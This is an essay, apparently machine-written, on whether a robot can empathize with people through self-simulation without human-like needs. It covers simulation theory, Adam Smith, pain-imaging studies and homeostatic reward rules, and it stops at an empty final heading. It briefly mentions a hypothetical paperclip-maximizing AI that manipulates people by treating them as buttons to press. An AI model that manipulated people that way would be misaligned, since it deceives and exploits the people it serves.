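# Does empathy by self-simulation require needs like the other's?

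## The question and the argument behind it

Self-simulation is one proposed answer to an old question in philosophy and psychology about how people come to know, or to feel, what another person is going through. On this account, they run their own mental or bodily processes as if they were in the other's situation, and take the result as a reading of the other. Presumably this works best when the two are alike, which raises a doubt about machines. A need is a condition that a being must keep satisfied to go on functioning or faring well. People need food, rest, company and an uninjured body, while a machine needs power, computing hardware and intact parts. If understanding others depends on self-simulation, a machine may have nothing in itself that resembles hunger, grief or bodily pain, and so may be unable to care about people in the way people care about one another.

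Suppose a robot that helps in a care home monitors its battery charge and the damage to its parts, and acts to keep the charge high and the damage low. Three residents are in the room. One has eaten nothing since yesterday, one learned this morning that her husband has died, and one has fallen and hurt his shoulder. If the robot has only its own two quantities to go on, low battery looks like a fair stand-in for hunger, since both mark a store that is running out, though a low battery doesn't cause cramps or thoughts of food. A damaged joint has something in common with a hurt shoulder. The widow's grief has no obvious counterpart, because neither quantity changes when somebody dies.

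*Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* (2018) describes an assistive robot for people who may feel pain while they work with it, for instance because of a shoulder injury. The robot detects faults in its own body, and each fault activates one of several classes of "synthetic pain". It projects the person's shoulder movement onto its own arm, generates the synthetic pain that corresponds to that movement, and adjusts its behaviour to the pain it predicts in the person. The design relies on a likeness between a human shoulder and a robot arm, and bereavement involves no such likeness because it isn't a movement the robot could project onto its body.

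### Four responses to another person's trouble

Writers use "empathy" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* (2008) cites an early definition by the psychologist Stotland that is broad enough to include envy and delight at another's misfortune. The argument about machines relies mainly on four narrower notions.

Mindreading is working out what another thinks, wants or feels, by any method, with or without feeling it. For example, someone who notices that Tom's fright embarrassed Mary and surprised Bill is mindreading (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, 1997). Mindreading doesn't imply goodwill, since a chess player who puts herself in her opponent's place to beat him is doing it too.

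Affect sharing is feeling something of the same kind as the other feels, because the other feels it. The observer must be at least dimly aware that the feeling comes from attending to someone else. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying does not meet this condition, which is why psychologists call that case emotional contagion. The feeling must also be about the same thing. A father who is happy because his son is happy does not yet share the son's happiness, which is about a new bicycle. Writers disagree about how similar the two feelings must be, and a stricter requirement is harder for the robot to meet. Some require very similar states. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only a feeling that fits the other's situation better than one's own, so an adult can empathize, in his sense, by feeling sad at the sight of a child who is playing happily and does not know that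 she is seriously ill.

Empathic concern, or care, is being moved to improve another's condition for the other's sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the social psychologist Batson (2009) contrasts this feeling *for* someone with feeling *as* someone feels. In his example, a passer-by can feel great concern for an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing that anyone could share. Batson treats the concern as an emotion that produces the motive to help, and it is this motive that matters for the argument about machines.

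Personal distress is discomfort that a person feels at another's suffering and wants to be rid of. It can look like care to an observer, because helping the sufferer is one way to end the discomfort. In *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, Nichols compares distress caught from another person to bad music from a stereo, which one can try to stop with the knobs or escape by leaving the room.

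These reactions tend to occur together. The encyclopedia's example is the funeral of a friend's child, where one mourner might have all of them. But four people at the funeral could each have only one. The funeral director sees that the mother cannot bear another speech and signals to the priest to finish, but feels nothing in particular himself (mindreading). A colleague who never met the child grieves for him as she watches the mother grieve (affect sharing). A neighbour doesn't grieve, but she is sorry for the mother and takes the younger children home so that the mother can rest (empathic concern). A cousin becomes so upset by the scene that he slips out to the car park, where he feels better (personal distress).

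The question of whether empathy requires needs like the other's combines three questions: whether such needs are necessary for accurate understanding, for shared feeling, or for caring. A yes to one does not settle the others. The funeral director would be a decent model for a robot that understands hunger without ever having been hungry. It is harder to say whether a robot could be like the neighbour, whom most people would want in a care home. A robot like the cousin would be no better than one that felt nothing, since it could relieve its distress by turning its camera away.

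### The shared-needs argument

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio did much to make the question practical. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they proposed machines that regulate their own internal condition as living bodies do, hoping that such machines might come to care about what they do. The website Nerdist quotes them as beginning the design "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability". With eight co-authors, they then applied the idea to empathy (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023). The group argued that current work on artificial empathy attends to its cognitive side and outward performance but leaves out feeling, and thereby promotes sociopathic behaviour. The worry is that such AI would resemble human sociopaths, who learn to respond to other people's emotions without caring about them. The group called instead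 for AI that is vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio told Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that an empathic AI must plan and act as though harm to others were happening to itself. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, define vulnerability more exactly. They call a body vulnerable if a worsening of its condition also weakens its ability to look after that condition. They had simulated agents use their own states to read one another, "assuming some level of physiological similarity".

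That last qualification is a problem for a robot among humans. Simulated agents of identical design already have the required similarity, but making a robot vulnerable gives it a robot's needs, not a human's. The shared-needs argument generalizes this point. The argument is a reconstruction whose premises come from different writers, most of whom would reject at least one of the other premises.

1. Empathy works by using oneself as the model.
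2. A model can return only states that its owner can have.
3. A machine's needs differ from human needs in the respects that matter.
4. No other route gives a good enough understanding of human needs.
5. Caring about someone depends on that understanding, or on shared feeling.

Conclusion: a machine without human-like needs cannot care about humans through empathy.

Premise 1 is the core of what philosophers call simulation theory. We don't need to store general information about what makes people tick, on this view, because "we just do the ticking for them" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that humans had little choice but to work this way. A brain is too complex for anyone to work out a theory of it from scratch in a lifetime, but everyone has a brain much like the one they want to understand and can make it behave similarly.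 This argument applies only to observers who have something similar, so it counts against empathy by simulation in the robot.

The wording of premise 2 is "can have", which is weaker than "has had". A woman who has never broken a bone still has the nerves and brain that would produce the pain, so she might be able to imagine it to some extent. The robot in the care home has no process that would produce grief, whatever its input. The philosopher Lawrence Blum, whom Nichols discusses, makes the related observation that inference from one's own feelings could not explain how people understand states of mind they have never been in. Blum concludes that people must have some further way of understanding each other. A defender of the shared-needs argument can accept his observation and draw a more pessimistic conclusion about machines, provided that this further way is unavailable to them, which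 premise 4 must establish.

Premise 3 depends mostly on the phrase "in the respects that matter". Robots do not eat, but low battery resembles hunger in some ways and not in others, and the premise has little content until someone specifies which similarities self-simulation requires. It might require fewer than intuition suggests. According to the neuroscientist Jean Decety, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, an observer's brain picks up another's pain as a signal of threat and a prompt to withdraw, without the felt quality of the pain. If he is right, a damage alarm may be closer to human empathy for pain than it seems, although it would still not help a robot empathize with the widow.

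Whether an understanding is "good enough", in premise 4, depends on what it is for. A robot can bring a sandwich to a hungry man with very little understanding of hunger, but sitting with the widow and knowing when to say nothing seems to take more. For the premise to hold, other possible routes to good enough understanding must also fail, including a general theory of how people work, direct perception of emotion in faces and voices, and learning from what people have said and written about themselves. Chatbots use the last route. *Tool or Companion?* (2026) describes their empathy as a product of learned linguistic patterns rather than of embodied emotion, and records a debate over whether it can count as genuine. That debate involves two disagreements, one over whether the patterns amount to understanding, which bears on premise 4, and one over whether understanding without bodily feeling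 could ever be enough for care, which bears on premise 5.

The argument depends on how one reads the "or" in premise 5. If care needs at least one of understanding or shared feeling, the argument has to rule out both, and it needs premise 4 to do so. If care always needs shared feeling, premise 4 is unnecessary. A robot that had learned everything about human grief from books would still fail to care, because the feeling could come only from simulation, and the robot's simulation cannot produce grief. The primatologist Frans de Waal leans toward this stronger reading. In an exchange with Batson, he cites the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who was good at imagining himself in other people's situations and used this skill to exploit them. De Waal holds that nobody would call this empathy without an emotional connection. Batson takes de Waal's model to imply that one must feel as another person feels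 before one can feel for them.

Neither reading of the argument implies that understanding is sufficient for care. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that only wants to make paperclips and must deal with humans to get them. It models people's reactions and does what will make them well disposed toward it, while treating them as devices with buttons to press. A defender of the shared-needs argument has no reason to object to this example.

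The conclusion is also limited to care *through empathy*, so a machine might still treat people well for some other reason. How reassuring this is depends on whether ethical behavior requires empathy. *Artificial consciousness* (2023) reports research guided by the hypothesis that a robot can behave ethically toward people only if it can empathize with them. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis and all five premises has to conclude that robots with only robot needs will not behave ethically toward people. In a reply under the essay, Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view, that human sympathy is one way for an AI to be friendly to people, and perhaps not the most reliable one.

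### Who rejects which premise

Theory-theorists think we read minds by using a tacit psychological theory, so they reject premise 1 as an account of how people understand each other and have little reason to grant premise 4. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, from Max Scheler to Dan Zahavi, also reject premise 1, because they think we perceive the anger in a face directly and do not have to re-create it in ourselves. Blum denies that inference from one's own feelings can fully explain how we understand others, which conflicts with premise 4, at least for human observers. Yudkowsky accepts premise 1 for humans and the gulf between human and machine in premise 3, but he rejects premises 1 and 4 for an AI, because he thinks it could model a human mind directly, as it would any other hypothesis.

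The researchers who want to build vulnerable machines accept that care needs feeling, so they must in effect deny premise 3, either by making a machine's needs more like ours or by holding that the remaining differences do not matter. Some critics of artificial empathy do not seem to dispute any of the five premises. *The compassion illusion* (2025), for example, objects that empathy without lived experience "reproduces emotion without vulnerability". Batson rejects premise 5 wherever it requires shared feeling, and he also denies that concern comes from seeing the other as similar to oneself. Nichols goes further against premise 5. On his account, altruistic motivation requires only the capacity to recognize that another is in distress and a separate affective mechanism that turns this recognition into concern.

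## How self-simulation is supposed to work

Philosophers who defend self-simulation usually trace the idea to Adam Smith. He wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we have no direct experience of what other people feel, so we can form an idea of it only "by conceiving what we ourselves should feel in the like situation". If we see a man on the rack, for example, we can't sense his agony while we ourselves are comfortable. We have to imagine it, and our imagination can copy only the impressions of our own senses. So we picture ourselves enduring the same torture, and we end up with a feeling that is weaker than his but not altogether unlike it.

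Smith's evidence is mostly everyday observation. People draw back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on someone else's, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and balances as the dancer does. He also noticed that seeing an emotion produces much less sympathy than knowing what caused it. When we hear a stranger wailing, we are more curious than sad, and we first ask what has happened. If we don't know what provoked an angry man, we are more likely to turn against him than against his enemies.

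If an observer's feeling depends mostly on the situation she imagines, she can feel something that the other person does not, as Smith accepts. We blush for a man who doesn't know he is being rude. We feel anguish at the sight of someone who has lost his reason, although he may be laughing and singing, because we imagine being in his condition while keeping the judgment to see how bad it is. We even pity the dead for lying in a cold grave. Nanay argues from such cases, in *Adam Smith's concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations*, that Smith's sympathy requires no match between the two people's states, and that philosophers are wrong to treat it as an early version of simulation theory. The cases do show that imagining oneself in a situation is an unreliable way to find out what the person in it feels. An onlooker who took her own anguish for the madman's would be mistaken about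 what he felt, though she would be right that something terrible had happened to him.

Smith also thought that people are bad at sympathizing with bodily needs. Diners find a ravenous companion unpleasant because they are not in the same bodily condition. Someone who reads about a siege shares the fear and grief of the starving people but does not get hungry. Losing a leg is worse than losing a mistress, yet only the loss of a mistress makes a good tragedy. He thought this was because we can adapt our imaginations to another person's imagination more easily than we can adapt our bodies to another's body. On this view, a human visitor to the care home would find the widow the easiest of the three residents to sympathize with, whereas the robot found her the hardest. It also follows that having the same needs does not guarantee shared feeling even among humans, since the well-fed reader needs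 food as much as the starving people do.

### Being in her place and being her

Near the end of the book, Smith takes up a case that his original formula does not seem to cover. A man can sympathize with a woman in childbirth, though he cannot possibly conceive of himself as suffering her pains "in his own proper person and character". Smith is arguing against philosophers who derive all human feeling from self-love. They could say that sympathy is selfish too, since it starts from imagining what would happen to me. Smith replies that when I condole with you on the death of your only son, "I change persons and characters". I consider what I would suffer if I were really you, rather than what I, with my own character and profession, would suffer if I had a son and he died.

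There are thus two things one might do on hearing of the widow's loss. A visitor whose own marriage was miserable could imagine herself in the widow's situation and feel mainly relief. To imagine being the widow, she would have to bring in the widow's forty years with a man she loved. The philosopher Robert Gordon, whose criticism Nanay reports, complains that Smith never properly separates the two. (They also seem to differ in their effects on helping, according to Batson and other psychologists.)

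Nanay thinks the difference may depend on how much one counts as part of the situation. Suppose someone attacks a woman in the street. Her physical situation includes whether she has a gun in her pocket. She may also know something she could use to blackmail the attacker, and this is part of her situation too, although it is a fact about her mind. The philosopher David Velleman takes a similar view of imagining that one is Napoleon. He says this is just imagining the battlefield of Austerlitz as Napoleon would have seen and heard it. If this is right, one changes persons by adding facts about the other person to what one imagines, and a robot could presumably learn many of those facts.

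Childbirth is a harder case, because a man could imagine every fact about the woman's circumstances and character and still feel nothing like a contraction. Smith claims that imagination copies only our own sensations, so it is puzzling that the man can sympathize with her, and Smith does not explain how he does. The man might imagine her pain by drawing on other pains he has had. Or he might share her fear and exhaustion but not her pain, as the reader of the siege does with hunger. I don't see a third option that fits Smith's theory. Both options require the man to have had some relevant feelings, but not necessarily the same ones as hers.

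### Goldman's procedure

In *Simulation Theory*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2005) sets out self-simulation as a procedure for predicting another person's decision. The observer pretends to have the other person's goals and beliefs, feeds them into her own decision-making system, lets it produce a pretend decision, and predicts that the other person will decide the same. The system runs "off-line", meaning that its output does not lead to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who stands outside a café, wants a beer and believes that the café sells it, so he decides to go in and does. An observer who imagines having Frank's desire and belief reaches an imagined decision to go in, but stays where she is.

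Pretending, in this procedure, is more than supposing. One can suppose that Mars is twice its actual size as a purely intellectual exercise. Goldman contrasts this with *enactive* imagining, which is trying to produce in oneself a state that normally arises in some other way, as when one visualizes an absent face or works up a feeling of dread. Some of the evidence that enactive imagining uses the mechanisms that normally produce such states comes from vision. After certain brain injuries, patients neglect the left half of what is in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. The care-home robot can suppose that the widow is grieving, but it apparently cannot imagine her grief enactively.

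The observer has to keep her own beliefs and desires out of the simulation. Suppose she wants to predict how an acquaintance will vote, and she thinks one candidate is obviously better. If she only imagines herself in the voting booth, she will predict a vote for that candidate. To do better, she might recall things he has said, or how he dresses and eats, and use these to imagine his point of view, as an actor does with a character. Suppressing one's own preferences is hard, so Goldman expects people to often attribute their own states of mind to others. He takes the frequency of this mistake as evidence for the theory, whereas Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, uses people's errors to argue against it.

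In the last step, the observer attributes the result to the other person. In Goldman's fuller model, the observer introspects the state that the simulation has produced, classifies it (as a decision to buy beer, say, or as disgust), and judges that the other person is in a state of that kind. Only this judgment counts as mindreading on his view.

The procedure gives the right answer if the observer's starting states and the process that works on them are the same as the other person's, or similar in the relevant ways. Goldman stated this condition in reply to an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett said that if he makes believe he is a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about the physics of bridges, and he asked why make-believe about another mind should be any different. Goldman agreed that simulating something very unlike oneself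 requires a theory. But people resemble one another, so one person's mind can carry out the same process as another's without a theory of how that process works. The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that the observer must still assume that people are alike, which is itself a bit of theory. Defenders answer that the likeness only has to exist, and the observer doesn't need to know about it.

By this standard, a robot imagining a widow is in roughly the same position as a person imagining a bridge. It can still imagine her, but it has to rely on a theory of grief, and the result will be only as accurate as that theory.

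An engineer might try to get around this by building the robot a separate module that takes in losses and produces something that works as human grief does, with no connection to the robot's own battery or joints. Under the encyclopedia's working definition, a simulated state must resemble the original and must come from reusing a mechanism of the kind that produces the original. The robot's module reuses nothing, so it does not meet the second requirement. However, the philosopher Jane Heal described a mind with one mechanism for real decisions and a second, working on identical principles, for imagined ones. She concluded that a definition of simulation should not depend on such details of construction.

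The module poses a problem for premise 2 of the shared-needs argument, which holds that a model can return only states its owner can have. If the module's states belong to the robot, the robot can have something like grief without human needs. If they don't, a model has returned a state its owner cannot have. A defender of the argument would probably reply that the module is actually a theory of grief, in which case the dispute is about premise 4 and other routes to understanding.

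### Where a difference can spoil the result

Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alan Leslie, who criticize simulation theory, argued that a simulation can go wrong only if the observer feeds in the wrong inputs or her system works differently from the other person's. Goldman's final step adds a third possible error, because the observer can also misread the output.

Wrong inputs are the easiest to correct. If the robot believes that the hungry resident has only skipped a snack, someone can tell it that he has eaten nothing since yesterday. Choosing good pretend inputs still takes some general knowledge of people, because the observer has to know which facts about a situation matter to the person in it.

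A difference in the process is more serious, because better information doesn't help. Even if the robot knows everything about the widow's marriage, its two quantities won't change. Heal thinks this limit applies between humans too. In her view, we can simulate how one thought gives someone a reason for another, as when someone who wants sushi and knows a restaurant's number decides to call it, but to predict how a drug will affect someone's state of mind, we need information about the drug. Hunger seems to involve both kinds of process. The hungry man decides to walk to the kitchen because he wants food, but his bad temper is more like the effect of a drug. If Heal is right, even another human can simulate only part of what hunger does to him.

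An empathizer can misread the output even when the simulation itself has gone well. A visitor who hates hospitals, for example, may mistake her own dread for the patient's. The robot would have trouble naming its state. A low-charge alarm could stand for hunger or tiredness, and the robot would need some knowledge of people to decide which applies to the man in the chair.

### Gordon's alternative

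Gordon thinks that Goldman's last step is unnecessary. In his example, I want to know Mr Tees's state of mind. I could imagine myself in his situation, inspect the result and attribute it to him. But I could also shift my whole point of view, much as an actor does when playing a character, so that in my imagination "I" refers to Mr Tees and "now" to the moment at which he acts. Gordon says that once I have made this shift, I am already representing his state of mind and don't need to look inward or infer his state from mine. To find out whether Mr Tees believes that the shop is open, I ask, in character, whether the shop is open. This shift is close to Smith's change of persons.

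Goldman objects that nobody literally turns into the person they imagine. The observer must still identify the imagined state and ascribe it to the other person, because imagining being in a state doesn't amount to believing that someone else is in it. Peter Carruthers points out that Gordon's method of asking about the world works for beliefs at best. It is hard to see what one would ask about the world to discover a fear or an intention, and the same seems true of pain.

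Gordon's later *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* says more about how an observer handles differences from the other person. The observer starts by projecting their own perspective *onto* the other person, then corrects the projection until they have projected themselves *into* the other's perspective. If there is a puddle in a stranger's path, I expect her to walk around it, because I would. If she walks straight through, I look for a change to my assumptions that would explain it (perhaps she is running a race). Gordon compares this to video compression. Successive frames of a film are nearly identical, so treating each frame as a prediction of the next and storing only the differences saves space.

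On this account, the observer can start with a bad guess and improve it. But starting from oneself saves no work when the other is different in almost every way. A robot that did so would expect a hungry man to look for a power socket, and it would have to correct almost everything else too. After enough corrections, it would have a learned model of people in which its own needs played hardly any part. That might be a good way to understand people, but the robot would no longer be using itself as the model.

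Behavioural evidence alone may not show whether people work out others' goals by self-simulation, as Gordon proposes. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum built a computational model of how observers infer someone's goals by reasoning backwards from actions. They took the observer to be using a theory of planning but acknowledged, as Gordon notes, that the data would fit equally well if she were running her own planning system in reverse.

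### Mirroring and the perception-action account

Besides the deliberate imagining described so far, Goldman holds that there is a fast kind of simulation that is automatic, usually unconscious, and triggered by something the observer perceives. The idea owes much to the discovery of mirror neurons in the early 1990s, when researchers in Parma found cells in the brains of macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do so. A 2003 experiment suggests something similar for human disgust. Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and while they inhaled foul smells. Part of the left anterior insula, a region deep inside the brain, responded to both.

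Unlike deliberate imagination, mirroring does not require the observer to know the other's situation. She needs only a visible sign of the other's state and a mechanism that responds to it. A robot would lack a link from human faces to its own states, since a damage sensor does not react to a grimace. Researchers also dispute how much mirroring contributes to understanding. Some think it comes after the observer has worked out what the other is doing, and the imaging evidence alone shows only that mirroring and understanding occur together.

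The psychologist Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal made a broader claim in *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (2002). In their perception-action account, attending to another's state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state, the situation and the other individual. These representations then trigger the associated bodily responses, unless something inhibits those responses. They meant the account to cover everything from the contagious crying of newborns to an adult's considered sympathy.

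Because the observer's representations come from her own life, the account implies that empathy should be stronger toward those familiar or similar to her, and stronger for kinds of distress she has been through. A woman who has given birth should respond more to another woman's labour than Smith's male sympathizer does. Preston and de Waal cite a 1959 study by Russell Church in which rats pressed a lever for food while another rat received shocks. Rats that had been shocked earlier were more inclined to stop pressing, especially if their shocks had coincided with another rat's. This fits the prediction about past experience, but the rats may simply have learned that another rat's squeals meant trouble for them. If a learned association is enough to produce this response, a robot could acquire one too, for instance if people near it tended to wince just before something damaged its arm. It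 would then react to wincing without having anything much like human pain, although the reaction might be closer to alarm for itself than to empathy.

Gordon (2001), in *Empathy, Simulation, and PAM*, praised the evidence that Preston and de Waal had gathered but called their theory "poorly conceived" because it merely stipulates what simulation theory explains. The prediction that people respond more to those who resemble them does not favour either theory, since Goldman's procedure also works best between similar people. The stronger response could also have more ordinary causes, such as loyalty to one's own group or knowing more about people like oneself.

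The account predicts that empathy weakens as the observer becomes less similar to the other, but it doesn't specify how different an observer must be to have no empathy at all. For the shared-needs argument, it therefore supports the view that a robot would be at a disadvantage, but further argument is needed to show that a robot couldn't empathize.

### Felt pain and observed pain in the brain

Researchers looking for the shared representations that these theories require have concentrated on pain. In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women, each with her partner sitting beside the scanner. Electrodes delivered shocks to the woman's hand or to the man's, and a coloured signal showed her who was about to get one and whether it would hurt. Parts of the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions associated with how unpleasant pain is, responded in both cases. Regions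 that register where a pain is and how it feels on the skin responded mainly to the woman's own shocks. The paper's title, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, gives the conclusion.

The overlap may not reflect a shared response. Both regions respond to many things besides pain. The smallest unit a scanner can resolve also contains a very large number of neurons, so two different groups of cells in the same place would look like one.

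Anjali Krishnan and colleagues tried to address this problem in 2016 by looking at patterns of activity across the whole brain. Their volunteers felt painful heat and also looked at photographs of hands and feet in painful situations. The researchers trained one statistical pattern to predict how much the heat hurt and another to predict how much pain the volunteers saw in the photographs. Each pattern distinguished high from low pain of its own kind with 100% accuracy in people it had not been trained on, but did no better than chance on the other kind. The pattern for observed pain also included regions that people use when they think about other minds, which roughly fits theory-theory.

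This is good evidence that the brain does not represent the intensity of observed pain simply by running a weaker copy of felt pain. The two experiences may still share components that a pattern trained to separate high from low intensity can miss. Photographs of injured hands are also a different stimulus from a partner receiving shocks in the same room.

An experiment that intervened on pain, rather than just recording it, suggests that felt pain and empathy for pain depend partly on the same processes. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers a sham painkiller, which reduced both the pain they reported from their own shocks and their empathy for another person receiving shocks. When the researchers added a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, both effects went away. Studying people who have never been able to feel pain is a more direct way to test how much empathy needs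 these shared processes.

The brain studies support a modest version of premise 1, the premise that empathy works by using oneself as the model. When people respond to another's pain, they probably use some of what they use to feel their own, and what they reuse has more to do with how bad the pain is than with what it feels like on the skin. The premise is much less plausible as a claim about all empathy, and leading simulation theorists do not defend that claim. Goldman allows that some mindreading proceeds entirely by theory, and Heal leaves a good part of mental life to theory. To the extent that they are right, the shared-needs argument depends on premise 4, which rules out other routes to understanding.

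## What it would mean for a machine's needs to be like ours

Premise 3 of the shared-needs argument is that a machine's needs differ from human needs in the respects that matter. Whether this is true depends on how similar two needs must be for one to stand in for the other, which depends on what a need is.

Philosophers often say that people need whatever they require to avoid harm. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, thinks this is roughly right for what he calls welfare needs, such as the need for a toothbrush or a friend. A goal need, such as the need for a match to light a cigarette, exists only because someone has that goal. Colton also points out that needing something does not imply lacking it. People need air while they are breathing it, and a robot with a full battery still needs charge.

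Some apparent needs belong to someone other than the person or thing said to have them. When a manager says that an employee needs firing, the firing would serve the firm, so Colton concludes that the need is not the employee's. A torch's apparent need for batteries likewise belongs to the person who wants light. The care-home robot is a better candidate for having needs of its own, since it tracks its battery charge and acts to restore it.

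How alike two needs look also depends on how generally one describes them. Colton imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. She needs warm clothes, but she also needs a large campfire, and she would agree that she needs a dune buggy. The philosopher David Wiggins held, roughly, that a person needs something only if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm. On his account, she needs only "something that will keep her warm or take her to safety", because any one of the three might save her. Colton wants to count the specific needs too, and proposes that she needs a fire if her life would go worse, in a certain way, without it than with it. Similarly, the hungry man needs a sandwich and the robot needs a charger, but both need energy, so one can make their needs match or differ by choosing how generally to describe them.

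### Four grades of likeness

It helps to separate four grades, from the closest likeness to none:

1. The same need. Both beings need the same thing for the same reason, as two people need water.
2. The same structure. Each being regulates some variable around a set point. The matter becomes more urgent as the variable moves away from the set point, and moving back brings relief. The variables themselves can be different.
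3. Only a good-or-bad dimension. Some states are better and others worse for each being, but the states have nothing else in common.
4. No needs. One of the two regulates nothing on its own behalf.

A robot probably comes nearest to having the same need as a person when it overheats. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) compare hot motors to feeling too hot, and low battery to hunger. But the set points differ, since a motor can run at temperatures that would kill a person. The vulnerable machines that Man and Damasio proposed would have needs with the same structure as those of living bodies.

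A chess program that learns from wins and losses has a good-or-bad dimension and little else. Losing is bad in the sense that training makes the moves that led to it less likely, but the program has no store that runs down. Lim and Yalçin also describe a way to give a robot a common measure of trouble. The robot would send its low-battery signal through a central hub, modelled on the insula, which would mark the state as negative and switch on a red light. Getting stuck under a chair would trigger the same light through the same hub. A robot that used this hub as its model of people could register that the hungry man and the widow were both in a bad state and call a nurse, but it could not identify which of them needed food.

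An ordinary chatbot has no needs in the sense of the fourth grade. It depends on electricity but does nothing to maintain the supply, which people and other systems look after.

A robot could presumably learn something specific about hunger through self-simulation only if it had a need with at least the same structure. It could then work out that hunger gets worse without food, and that a person who keeps eating eventually has enough.

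### The homeostatic reward rule

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this structure a mathematical form. They started from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such theories usually take the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin derived it from the state of the body. They defined drive, D, as a measure of how far the body's internal variables are from their set points, and reward as the amount by which drive falls. Yoshida and Man use the same rule for their simulated agents, with a positive constant β that sets the scale:

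reward = β(D now − D next)

Suppose the care-home robot's battery has a set point of 0.8 of full charge, and D is the squared distance of its charge from that point. At a charge of 0.4, D is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. Charging in equal steps gives the following rewards.

| Charging step | D now | D next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12β |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04β |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04β |

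The same amount of electricity earns three times as much reward in the first step as in the second, and earns a penalty in the third. Like hunger, the robot's want fades as it is met. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats had to do more work for each successive reward, and hungrier rats kept going longer.

The fading comes from squaring the distance. If D were the plain distance, each of the first two steps would earn 0.2β, and the robot would want the last bit of charge as much as the first. Two robots that both follow the homeostatic rule can therefore have quite different wants.

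The rule also works properly only if the agent discounts later rewards, valuing them less than earlier ones. Suppose the robot lets its charge fall from 0.4 to 0.1 before going to the charger. It loses 0.33β on the way down and gains 0.49β on the way up to 0.8, for a total of 0.16β, which is exactly what it would have gained by charging at once. Without discounting, it would have no reason to avoid nearly running out. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, maximizing reward is the same as staying as close as possible to the set points over time.

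One unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. With several variables, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance from its set point to a power *n*, add the results, and take the *m*-th root of the sum. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, a battery on its own behaves exactly as in the table. But if the robot also has a damage reading 0.4 away from its set point, charging from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers D from about 0.226 to 0.165 and earns 0.061β, roughly half of what an undamaged robot would get. Animals show similar effects, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

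A machine's need for compute may have no point of satiety, as hunger does. If each doubling of computing power improves a machine's results by the same amount, going from 100 processors to 200 helps as much as going from 200 to 400. Returns diminish with each extra processor, but the machine never has enough. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) lists homeostasis and diminishing returns as separate themes for testing the safety of AI agents. A designer could give compute a set point, for instance by rewarding a robot for answering within a tenth of a second and penalizing it for using more processors than that requires. Without a set point, a want for compute seems more like some people's want for money than like hunger. A robot that used this want to model a hungry man would expect him to keep eating after he was full.

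### Hunger and a low battery

Hunger has the structure that the rule describes, but it also has machinery that an ordinary battery gauge lacks. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) studied this machinery in mice in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*. They activated AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, and measured the release of dopamine, which reflects how much an animal values a reward. Activating the neurons had little effect on dopamine until food appeared, when the dopamine response was much larger than usual. The response to a plastic tube did not increase, and the response to cocaine fell. Hunger in these mice apparently made food more rewarding and at least one other reward less so, roughly as the formula for competing needs predicts.

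The mice also had to learn what counted as food. Unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellets produced only a modest dopamine response at first, and a much larger one once the mice had some experience of them. From this and earlier work, Bacharach and colleagues conclude that hunger is unpleasant in itself but makes eating much more rewarding.

Hunger signals also respond before the body has received any energy. AgRP neurons become less active when an animal detects that food is available, according to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, and they need confirmation from the gut to stay that way after a meal. Thirst works similarly. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet when researchers divided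 the water between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount. Water therefore had to reach the mouth to be rewarding, even though water sent to the stomach also helped satisfy the animals' thirst.

An engineer could copy much of this. The robot's low-charge signal could weaken when its camera finds the dock and return if no current flows, and the robot could learn from experience which sockets work. It could even act tired. Lim and Yalçin suggest that a robotic vacuum cleaner might lower its top speed to save charge, much as a dog with little energy lies down. Present-day robots may lack these features, but their need for electricity doesn't prevent anyone from adding them, so hunger gives premise 3 only weak support.

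A good fit with the homeostatic rule would show only that the robot resembles a *model* of hunger. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* acknowledges that it is hard to say how to observe the drive function in a brain. Some neural activity seems to track the body's internal state, but researchers do not know whether it represents that state or the drive computed from it.

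### Pain and a damaged arm

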